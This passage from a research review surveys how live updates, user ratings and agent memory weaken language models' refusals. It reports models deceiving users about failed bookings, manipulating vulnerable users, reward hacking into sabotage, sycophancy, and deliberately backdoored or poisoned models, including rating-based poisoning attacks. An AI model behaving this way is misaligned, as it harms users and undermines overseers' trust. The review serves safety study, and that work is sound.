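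Earlier research that Bach and colleagues build on found that small random changes to a model's weights barely affect its refusals until the changes reach a certain size, and then the refusals collapse. If live updates behave like this, a model tested after every update might get steady results for months and then suddenly fail. A developer could look for this threshold by changing a copy's weights in many random directions and testing each altered copy. In the preliminary experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B on the large-gradient examples cut the safety margin before this threshold to 62 per cent of its original value, while training on examples near the median kept 83 per cent. But the measurement uses 100 directions and a lot of compute, which makes it hard to fit into a five-hour update cycle.

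### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one subject can also change a model's norms on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises whose answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for and was not told about. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were seriously misaligned, while the ordinary GPT-4o gave no such answers. For instance, the fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave people dangerous advice.

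The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the exercises contained the same insecure code but the user explained that it was for a class on computer security. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and the apparent intention behind the answers seems to have mattered. Unlike a model that has merely lost its refusals, the affected model still refused many directly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals could miss much of the problem.

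Other groups soon reproduced the effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice, including in models with as few as half a billion weights. OpenAI's researchers traced much of the misbehaviour to an internal pattern that is also active when a model writes lines for a morally dubious character. They could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by strengthening or weakening that pattern, and they largely restored the model by training it on a few hundred good examples. These results fit the idea that training on bad answers makes a model more likely to act like a character it could already portray, instead of teaching it new values.

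Most of these experiments trained models only on bad answers, which would not happen in live use. Research on reward hacking comes closest to learning from use. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also became more willing to deceive and to sabotage work in other settings. The researchers had first given it documents describing such cheats, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen without them. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks removed most of the effect on its behavior in other settings.

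Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions were far milder than that cheating, and Cursor has reported no wider change. But the result is a reason for developers who discover a reward hack to test the model's general conduct as well as fix the reward.

### Two models that give the same answers

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that even if a model passes thorough testing, the tests cannot guarantee how it will behave after just one more update.

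A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates the reason. Its output is a × b × x, where x is the input. In model A, both weights are 1. In model B, a is 10 and b is 0.1. Because 10 × 0.1 = 1, the two models give the same output for every input, and nobody can tell them apart by asking questions.

Models A and B give the same output for every input, but a single training step makes their outputs differ widely. Both are trained on one example with input 1 and correct output 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. Because the error is 1, the update adds 0.1 × b to a and 0.1 × a to b. In model A, both weights rise from 1 to 1.1, and the output rises from 1 to 1.21. In model B, a rises from 10 to 10.01 and b from 0.1 to 1.1, so the output rises from 1 to about 11.

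Bakman and colleagues apply the same method on a much larger scale in a large network, rewriting its last layers so that every answer stays the same but the next update has a different effect. They show that, for any list of forbidden answers and any update data, some rewriting makes the network give a forbidden answer after one step. The number of forbidden answers the network can hide grows in proportion to its number of spare internal units.

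The researchers then built fragile versions of two real language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained each one to behave well at first but misbehave after a single update on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. After the update, the share of AdvBench's harmful requests to which the fragile Llama gave safe answers fell from 95 to 9 per cent. The model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55 to 6 per cent because it had started giving false answers, and it revealed information that it had appeared to have forgotten.

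Bakman and colleagues made these models fragile on purpose, and say they do not know whether such fragility ever arises by itself. The ordinary Llama went from 97.5 to 97.3 per cent safe answers after the same update. The hidden behaviour also depended somewhat on the kind of update, since the fragile Llama still gave 92 per cent safe answers after an update on maths problems. The attempt to build a fragile model failed when the step was a tenth as large. In a two-page summary, also called *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, they add that the misbehaviour persisted over hundreds of further updates.

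The ordinary Mistral-7B was less stable than the ordinary Llama. One update on maths problems lowered its share of safe answers on AdvBench from 85.2 to 78.6 per cent. Its scores on the other two sets of harmful requests fell by only one to three points, so some of the AdvBench drop may be noise.

Despite the proof, question-and-answer tests can still be useful for a model that keeps learning. If the developer tests each new checkpoint and serves exactly that checkpoint, the results apply to the model users get. They do not reliably predict how the next checkpoint will behave, so the developer has to repeat the test after every update.

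Testers could also apply a trial update to a copy of the model and question it again. This would reveal fragility only to that kind of update. The fragile Llama would have passed a trial with maths problems but failed one with everyday instructions. Bakman and colleagues conclude that testers need to examine the weights, the update method or the behaviour after updating. The danger is most concrete when a developer trains a stranger's openly available model on live use, because someone may have deliberately made it fragile.

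### Keeping some lessons in text

A developer can also reduce the amount of learning that goes into the weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) describes Fast-Slow Training, which splits the learning between a written prompt and the weights. At the start of each cycle, a second language model reads the trained model's recent attempts, identifies what went wrong and proposes changes to the prompt. The method keeps the best four or eight prompts and uses them during the next six reinforcement learning updates to the weights.

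With some of the task's lessons in the prompt, the weights moved less. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the next word:

D = Σ p(word) × log [p(word) / q(word)]

Here p is the trained model's probability and q the original's. If the original model gives two words equal chances and the trained one prefers the first by 90 to 10, D is 0.37. Tiwari and colleagues report a divergence up to 70 per cent lower than with reinforcement learning alone, at the same level of performance. In this example, a 70 per cent reduction would lower D to 0.11, equivalent to a preference of 73 to 27.

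The reduction varied a lot. On open medical questions, Fast-Slow Training lowered divergence by about two-thirds for one model but by only 17 per cent for another, OLMo-3-7B (0.059 with it and 0.071 without).

Fast-Slow Training also preserved the model's ability to learn. The researchers trained an eight-billion-weight model on checking facts, then on predicting the output of programs, then on physics, with 200 updates for each. Ordinary reinforcement learning stalled on the second task, where accuracy rose from 18.5 per cent to a peak of only 21.1 per cent, while Fast-Slow Training reached 39.8 per cent. Neither replay nor a divergence penalty helped, although replay had protected refusals very effectively in *Unforgotten Safety*. The model retained the first task about equally well under all the methods, so replay had little forgetting to prevent.

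This is encouraging for continual learning but only indirect evidence about norms, because Tiwari and colleagues published no test of refusals. They measured average divergence on prompts from the tasks they were training, such as physics questions. That average didn't include dangerous requests, so a model could stay close to the original on the task prompts and still change its answers to those requests. For the medical questions, they also measured divergence without the learned prompt, which leaves out any changes caused by the prompt itself.

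The learned prompts contained small norms. One written for predicting program output tells the model never to reply that it "cannot compute" the result. One for maths tells it to say that a question has no answer if a necessary diagram is missing. Nobody at the laboratory decided when the model should decline to answer, and the two prompts ended up with different rules. But a developer can read these rules and delete a bad one.

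Divergence is also a useful warning signal. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained three models of about a billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop, on three tasks in turn: classifying statements by central banks, school science and arithmetic. After each task, they ran the model on a fixed set of reference prompts kept out of training. They recorded how far its next-word probabilities had diverged from the original model's, how uncertain its predictions were, and the gap between its top two predictions.

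Training on arithmetic caused the largest divergence in all three models, and Google's Gemma was the most sensitive. In some cases, task scores looked acceptable while the model's responses to the reference prompts showed harmful changes. Paula and colleagues trained on only 500 examples per task, or about 31 weight updates, so a model can drift measurably within a very short run.

Such monitoring takes little compute because the model only has to predict one word for each prompt. A developer could include harmful requests among the reference prompts and see the probability of a refusal begin to fall before the model complied. However, the measure does not show whether a large divergence is a change for the worse, and it would miss a hair-trigger model, whose probabilities are identical to a sound model's until the update arrives.

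### From a few tasks to thousands of updates

The experiments make it very likely that a model updated from ordinary use would lose some of its refusals unless its developer acted to keep them. The loss appeared in several model families, with different harmless tasks and in separate laboratories. The rates measured in one experiment cannot be assumed to hold elsewhere, because even within a single study, compliance with harmful requests after harmless training ranged from 6 to 66 per cent, depending on the task.

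Live updating could change a model's norms less than these experiments did. Most of them trained models to imitate text that someone else had written, which can differ sharply from what the model would have said. Cursor's system uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and Tiwari and colleagues cite research showing that this method tends to find solutions close to the starting point. Frontier models are also much larger than the tested models, which mostly had between one and eight billion weights, and their safety training is more extensive. It is uncertain whether size helps, because Bakman and colleagues found that more trainable weights leave more room for hidden behaviour.

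Learning after release could also weaken a model's norms more than these experiments suggest. The researchers chose the tasks, and the data in the clean runs contained nothing aimed at the model's norms, whereas some real users want refusals to disappear. The tests also mostly used single, direct requests scored by an automatic judge, so they would not detect a model that flatters more or gives way after three rounds of persuasion.

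The greatest uncertainty is the effect of longer training. Bach and colleagues trained on four tasks in a row, and Paula and colleagues on three. Tiwari and colleagues used six short puzzle tasks in a row, with 100 weight updates per task and 32 problems per update, or about 19,000 problems in all. Cursor's five-hour cycle would complete six update cycles in 30 hours. None of the 2026 experiments tested a model's refusals over hundreds of update cycles on mixed requests, so it is unknown whether the loss would level off, continue steadily or end in a sudden collapse.

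Remedies that work over a few tasks may also behave differently over many. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, designed a method for teaching a model successive sets of human preferences, and tested it on six. The method concentrates training on the preferences the model gets wrong. An example gets a weight of (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, if the model already favours the right answer with a probability of 0.9, and a weight of 0.81 if the probability is only 0.1. After each task, the method scales down the part of the change to the model's weights that overlaps with what it learned from earlier tasks. Li and colleagues report that the method preserved earlier preferences better than existing methods did.

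LifeAlign also replays old examples from a store of fixed size. It adds a fifth of each new task's data to the store and, when the store is full, discards the oldest examples. This may work well over six tasks, but in a system that updates every five hours, the developer's original safety training examples would be the oldest and would be discarded first. A developer could prevent this by reserving permanent space for them.

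## Experiments on training from users' reactions

People who get a poor answer from a chatbot often say so in their next message. They report that the code crashed, repeat an instruction the model ignored, or ask for a plainer style. Researchers have begun to train models on these replies, as well as on ratings, and to test how few users it takes to change the model's behavior. This is closer to learning during deployment than further training on school mathematics is, because the training data comes from the model's users.

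### The next message as hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use a person's next message as hindsight about the previous answer. Their method needs no ratings, paid reviewers or separate judge. After the user replies, a program shows the same model the original request again, together with the reply and an instruction to use it as guidance. The program then goes through the original answer word by word and gives each word a score:

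score = log [P(word | request and reply) / P(word | request alone)]

Training makes words with positive scores more likely when the model sees such a request again, and words with negative scores less likely.

In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model says yes but adds a sentence, and the user complains. Suppose the model gave the extra words a probability of 0.6 before the complaint, but gives them only 0.1 with the complaint in its context. Their score is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. If the probability of "yes" goes from 0.90 to 0.95, its score is about 0.05. The update strongly discourages the extra words and barely affects the answer, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against both.

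The researchers trained four models on real conversations from WildChat, the collection in which Qiu and colleagues had looked for signs of lock-in. They started with about 20,000 conversations that an earlier team had selected because users gave some sign of what they thought of the answers. About 14,000 of these contained a follow-up message, and these provided around 50,000 exchanges for training.

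The gains were mostly small. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. It also improved slightly on tests of instruction following, creative writing, general knowledge, and hard maths and programming questions. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 per cent on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard maths and programming questions. Two versions of OLMo-3-7B gained less than two points on every test. Training Qwen3-4B to copy the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval win rate to 18.9 per cent, so the improvement did not come from imitating them.

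Many follow-up messages are unrelated to the answer before them, as when someone who has just received a draft email asks for 27 × 4. Such a message barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the scores stay close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from it. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this only on a few illustrative examples, but they also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations. Its AlpacaEval win rate still rose, to 50.7 per cent, and its score on the hard maths and programming questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

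The method also adapted a model to one user's tastes. A simulated user (another language model playing a part) wanted short, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge playing the same user preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its style. Further use may therefore undo good lessons as easily as bad ones.

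The real conversations came from old logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so only the simulated users reacted to the model being trained. The study therefore did not test live updates with real people.

### What a reply can teach about refusals

Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not by itself distinguish benign from adversarial signals. They prove that, under strong simplifying assumptions about users and models, raising the scores amounts to raising the satisfaction of whoever wrote the reply, so an attacker's satisfaction counts in the same way as anyone else's.

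This method could weaken the refusals of CodeBot, the imaginary assistant whose users claim to be testing their own networks. If the model would comply after reading that claim, the words of its refusal get negative scores. The update then makes the refusal less likely in response to the original request alone, so the next user may not need to offer any explanation. If the model would still refuse after reading the claim, the scores should stay near zero and little would change. The method would therefore tend to make the model comply immediately with requests that users can already persuade it to accept.

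This is a prediction from the formula, and the published benchmarks did not test refusals. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's reply, so that the model would use them to interpret feedback, but they did not test this.

### Homework without obvious signs of AI

Ordinary users can also shift a norm without attacking the system. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on its conversations with three simulated users. A student used it to do maths homework and wanted to hide that AI had helped. A teaching assistant used it to grade the homework and wanted detailed comments, and a teacher used it to write warm messages to the student.

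The student objected whenever an answer contained bold type, numbered lists or a boxed result. A separate judging program used the student's reaction to score each answer. If the reaction contained a usable correction, the program also turned that correction into a short hint. Training combined the score with a word-by-word comparison like the one in the hindsight method. The weights changed after every 16 training samples.

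Each new session opened with a fixed message that did not mention the student's preferences. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions it took for the model's first answer to meet those preferences in three sessions in a row. On average, the student needed 19.2 sessions when training the model alone and 11.6 when all three people shared one model. The researchers suspect that the three sets of preferences reinforced one another.

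A school might well consider this helping a student cheat, yet no single message in the exchange looks dangerous. Asking for plain prose instead of a numbered list is reasonable, and a filter for harmful content would have no reason to remove the request. The teacher trained the same model but commented only on the tone of the messages to the student, so the training signal never included the teacher's interest in knowing who had done the homework.

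The test checked only formatting, so it does not show that the homework would have fooled a teacher. The researchers also did not test whether the original model would have objected to concealing its help, so the student may have faced no resistance from it. Because the three people did different jobs, the experiment does not show what would happen to another student who liked numbered lists.

### Manipulating the users who reward it

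A model can also learn different norms for different users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users and trained a model on them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the simulated conversations.

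In one setting, simulated users described a harmful desire, such as wanting to take drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged it. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed, and users tended to give poor ratings if it admitted the failure. When every simulated user rated responses this way, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

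The researchers then changed the first setting so that only a minority of users, as few as 2 per cent, rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the minority shrank.

A model can get more positive feedback by targeting its responses to different users. Suppose that, out of 100 users, 98 give a thumbs-up to sensible advice and two give one to encouragement. The model gets 98 thumbs-up if it gives everyone sensible advice, two if it encourages everyone, and can get all 100 if it can tell the groups apart. The training signal therefore favours treating the two users differently, even if they have no influence over the other 98.

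If the model gave harmful advice to all of the 2 per cent of users who rewarded it and to nobody else, the average rate across all users would be only 2 per cent. Standard tests can miss the behaviour because their questions lack the background details that trigger it. Williams and colleagues ran public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and when 2 per cent of users rewarded bad advice, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Even when all users rewarded it, the scores often hardly changed. The researchers recommend examining conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

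Mixing safety examples into the training data (replay) did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Replay had worked far better in *Unforgotten Safety*, probably because nothing in the maths problems used there rewarded harmful answers, whereas users' ratings rewarded them directly here.

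The other remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. It often helped, but in the booking setting it led to subtler manipulation. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk people out of travelling.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they admit that some of the scenarios were unrealistic. Their results show what a model can learn from such users but don't measure how common those users are. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights, so it was not peculiar to Llama. They also cite a separate study with real people, in which training on human approval taught models to mislead their evaluators. Five months after they published, GPT-4o's flattery suggested that real users' clicks could help change how a major product behaves, though it is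 not evidence that the model targeted particular users.

### Deliberate capture through ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one person with an ordinary account could change a shared model by rating its answers. People had some reason to doubt this, because a user can only approve or disapprove of what the model has written, and thousands of other people are rating it too. The researchers combined hostile ratings with ordinary ones and trained two models of about seven billion weights on the mixture.

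In one test, 200 of the 2,000 ratings promoted a false claim about an invented animal. Afterwards the main model chose the false claim in up to 65 per cent of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5 per cent before. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only the model's abilities would probably have missed the attack.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Its answers usually reflected its earlier training, and even with 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000 it repeated false material in only 16 per cent of them. Hostile ratings taught insecure programming more easily. With 200 of them, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60 per cent of open-ended tasks. A second common training method had a far smaller effect, with a rate of about 11 per cent in multiple-choice questions about the invented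 animal.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that getting a model to favour something it already does sometimes is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, users' ratings may change a model's norms more easily than its knowledge. A safety-trained model can already both refuse and comply, so ratings only have to change how often it does each.

The experiment shows that one person could supply enough ratings to affect a model if a developer trained on them without checking. The researchers assembled the ratings themselves rather than attacking a live service, and commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders cannot test.

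### Why a few hundred examples can be enough

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, 100 hostile ratings were still effective among 10,000 ordinary ones. After training, the model chose the false claim 73 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent before.

A larger experiment found the same pattern in pre-training. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and planted a small number of poisoned documents in the training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. With 100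 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

Ordinary data do not dilute such an attack much because they rarely concern the same subject. Suppose a service collects two million ratings and 200 of them promote a false claim about an obscure product. Those 200 are 0.01 per cent of the total but may be the only ratings that mention the product. If the attacker instead wants the model to stop refusing requests for malware, and 20,000 honest ratings favour those refusals, the 200 hostile ratings are outnumbered 100 to one. A larger user base therefore protects norms that come up often better than norms that rarely do.

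Someone who plants a poisoned web page writes every word of it, whereas a hostile rating can only reinforce text that the model produced. Pre-training also happens long before release, and later training can weaken the poison's effect. In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Feedback arrives late in training, and in a system that updates every few hours, an attacker could see the effect of their ratings and send more. But a developer knows which account sent each rating and seldom knows who wrote a web page.

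Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, where the poisoned examples taught models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. But the attackers in these tests could write the examples in full, which ordinary users cannot do.

### Separating helpers from trolls

Meta's researchers had already tried to use account records as a defence in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). They trained a small program to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from a simulated mixture of users, half of them honest "helpers" and half trolls. Each user labelled about ten messages. The trolls gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time, so about 40 per cent of all labels were wrong.

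Their filters detect labels that conflict with the rest of the data. The researchers split the messages into parts, train on all but one, and predict the labels in the part left out. They treat a label as suspicious if it differs from the prediction. One filter deletes each suspicious example. Another deletes everything from the users with the largest number of suspicious labels. A combined filter removes those users first and then deletes the remaining suspicious examples. A softer version gives each example a score that also depends on how trustworthy the user's other labels look.

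The table below gives the percentage of new messages that the program misclassified after training. In the last column, the trolls supplied only abuse that was hard to recognise and labelled all of it safe.

| Filter | All users honest | Half are ordinary trolls | Half pass off subtle abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 31 | 21 |
| Suspicious examples | 5 | 19 | 31 |
| Suspicious users | 6 | 23 | 38 |
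| Users, then examples | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| Softer score using the user's record | 4 | 15 | 30 |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4 | 8 | 5 |

The combined filter removed most of the damage from ordinary trolls. Judging users as well as single examples helped because trolls tend to offend repeatedly. Removing all of a user's examples worked less well, since even these trolls labelled some messages correctly. When every user was honest, most of the filters discarded good data and raised the error rate from 4 per cent to 5 or 6 per cent.

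These filters made matters worse when trolls labelled subtle abuse as safe. The program had no correctly labelled examples of that kind of abuse, so the false labels did not conflict with anything it had learned, and the filters often removed honest data instead. Filters could miss hostile ratings on an obscure subject for the same reason.

Ju and colleagues also tested the softer score on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. The score identified bad messages more accurately than judging each message separately, which suggests that user records also help beyond simulated trolls.

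The filters pose a further problem for norms because they treat people who often disagree with the program's predictions as suspicious, and these people may include an honest minority. Suppose most users accept a joke that members of a small religious group report as abusive. The group's reports would look like a troll's, and deleting them would make the next version even less likely to agree with the group. Ju and colleagues did not study repeated rounds of training and say it is unknown whether errors would build up or correct themselves.

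### Attackers, heavy users and majority taste

A thumbs-up for a reckless answer may come from an attacker, an enthusiast who rates everything, or one of many people who liked it. The click looks the same in each case, but the remedy depends on who made it and why.

Attackers want a particular change and will adapt to whatever the developer does. Troll filters can catch careless attackers. A cap on ratings per account would force an attacker to run many accounts, which would give the developer more chances to notice. Neither measure is reliable against a patient attacker whose other ratings look normal.

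Heavy users usually mean no harm, and a troll filter may rate them as the most trustworthy users because the model has already learned to agree with them. The earlier arithmetic on rating shares showed that a cap on ratings suits this problem well. But none of these experiments measured how much extra influence a heavy user gains. Kleine Buening and colleagues' simulated user changed a model's style within 50 exchanges, but no other users shared the model. Wang and colleagues had three people share a model, but gave them different jobs. A direct test would give users conflicting preferences about the same task and let one of them supply a growing share of the feedback.

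The majority's tastes can shift a model's norms without an attacker, even if every user gives the same number of ratings. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree strongly with each user's views, however extreme. Capping the number of ratings per user would not have helped, because all the users rewarded agreement. This is capture only in the sense that users gain more influence over the model's norms than the developer intended, and some of the changes they want may be improvements.

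A developer who doesn't want majority taste to shape a model needs a standard other than users' approval, such as a fixed test of candour or reviewers who judge conversations they took no part in. Williams and colleagues argue that paid reviewers are harder to manipulate than users because the model normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it cannot tailor the answer to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn to exploit weaknesses that most reviewers share, including a preference for answers that agree with them.

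## Agents with fixed weights and lasting memory

An agent's behaviour can change even if its developer never updates the weights, because its actions also depend on what it has stored in persistent memory. The agent writes to this memory itself, for instance by saving a fact about the user, a summary of what worked or an instruction for next time. When the agent starts a new task, the software retrieves related records, which influence its answer. The agent may then use that answer to write another note that will influence later sessions.

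Suppose an agent books a flight with a tight connection and the user complains. The agent saves "prefers longer connections", and its next booking is better. If the user also complains about a warning that the ticket is non-refundable, the agent may save "does not want warnings about fares". The agent saves both notes in the same way, but the second slightly changes what the agent treats as acceptable.

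Some benchmarks of continual learning measure only improvement that comes from stored records. The first version of the Continual Learning Bench tested agents that relied on whole conversations, shortened histories, retrieved memories or notepads. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* points out that it did not test weight updates. A gain on this benchmark shows that a model uses its records well, and deleting the records would remove the gain.

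### ChatGPT's memory and OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI launched Dots, a product built around lasting memory, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents" that can work by themselves on complex projects and everyday tasks. A dot has its own computer and uses the apps its owner connects. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, it starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and learns how its owner likes to work. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that a dot also reads connected sources without being asked and saves "private notes" on what it finds. During this research it cannot send messages to other people or control a browser.

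Even the dot's owner cannot view or edit individual memories. Disconnecting an email account stops the dot from reading new messages but does not erase what it saved from old ones. In December OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers on its $20 Plus plan and to eligible plans in Europe. At that point owners could ask a dot not to use certain information, but they still could not delete individual memories, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. They have to delete the whole dot to clear its memory.

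ChatGPT's ordinary memory is easier to inspect. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that users can read and correct and, for some accounts, a list of saved memories that they can delete one by one. Parents can manage some of these controls for a linked teenager's account, and workspace administrators for their staff. But the summary leaves out some details, and the list of sources sometimes shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete it. A memory saved from a conversation can also remain after the user deletes that conversation. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to look for it in the summary, saved memories, old conversations, files and connected apps. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

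Deleting a dot does not delete ChatGPT's separate memories, so if those memories contain a mistake about the user, a replacement dot could start with the same mistake.

Some of a dot's limits do not depend on its memory. Owners can set Custom Rules for what it may do alone, and a separate check examines some actions before the dot takes them, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Owners must change passwords and transfer money between financial accounts themselves, as Diario TI's *OpenAI presenta dots, agentes de ChatGPT que trabajan entre conversaciones* reports. These limits should still work if a dot's notes have gone wrong, but they apply only to actions, so they would not detect a dot that had gradually begun to agree with everything its owner said.

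### Refusals after three rounds of notes

A self-evolving agent uses its experience to improve its methods as well as to serve a particular user. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such an agent would keep refusing harmful requests. The researchers used SE-Agent, a programming agent that writes down strategies from past attempts and consults them on new tasks. Its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, kept the same weights throughout. After the agent had spent three rounds on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the researchers sent it requests for harmful programs.

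With no memory, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of these requests and complied successfully with 0.6 per cent. With its strategies in the context, it refused 54.4 per cent and complied successfully with 20.6 per cent. In the remaining 25 per cent of cases it neither refused nor produced working harmful code, so refusals fell by 45 percentage points while successful compliance rose by 20. Nobody had attacked the agent or given it harmful examples to learn from.

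Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without examining it critically. This is plausible, because the strategies came from tasks in which the right response was always to write the program. However, the experiment compared an agent with strategies to one with no memory, and any long addition to the context might have weakened refusals somewhat. A control with unrelated text of the same length would have helped to separate the two effects.

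The researchers also tested seven leading models on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They gave each model an invented history of past actions and the ratings those actions had earned, followed by a new request for which the approach that had worked before was wrong. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60 per cent of cases when given the histories, whereas the models gave no unsafe responses without them. Shao and colleagues call this reward hacking during deployment, although no training takes place. Because they wrote the histories themselves, the rate shows how easily a bad record can mislead a model, but not how often agents collect such records.

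In a separate simulation, a customer service agent dealt with users for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. In models that trained their own weights instead, safety declined gradually. Ten requests per test are too few to measure the change precisely, since each answer changes the result by ten percentage points, but the researchers could use the logs to trace the failure to a single incident.

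Telling the agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions helped only partly. SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, recovering 12.5 of the 45 percentage points it had lost. In the 40 invented cases, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

Real memory stores mix good records with bad ones. *MemEvoBench* (April 2026) is a benchmark designed to test this situation. It covers eight categories of risk and places misleading records, including some that an agent picked up from faulty tools, among correct ones. In its example, a user tells a medical assistant that caffeine relieved a headache, and the assistant saves this as a lesson. A filter that removed only false statements would miss this record, because the report may be true for that user even though the lesson would harm someone whose headaches come from too much coffee.

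Agents can save procedures and programs as well as notes. Shao and colleagues let a system improve its own procedure for solving programming problems, again without changing the model's weights. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The final procedure looked innocuous. It generated three answers and selected one. If each answer independently had a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, and the procedure selected a refusal only when all three answers were refusals, the rate would fall to 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent. Three answers to the same request are not really independent, but the calculation shows how a preference for fuller answers can remove most refusals even if the procedure contains no instruction about them.

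### Stored profiles and agreement with the user

A memory of the user can make a model more agreeable, the same fault that OpenAI's April 2025 update produced in GPT-4o. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending it an average of 90 requests each. A program then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile.

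The researchers asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts adapted from posts on a Reddit forum, where readers had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Another language model classed an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. This model agreed with the majority of three human judges on 81.5 per cent of a sample of answers.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context (%) | Change with the student's conversations (points) | Change with the memory profile (points) |
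|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini's rate would rise from 30 to roughly 75 per cent. For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the long conversations it summarised. The facts in the profile are unlikely to explain this difference, because the conversations contained them too. The profile also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information the model has about the user. If they are right, a developer could reduce the problem by rewriting the instruction while keeping the memory.

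Conversations unrelated to the student also increased agreement, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. This makes it more likely that some of SE-Agent's lost refusals came from extra text in general.

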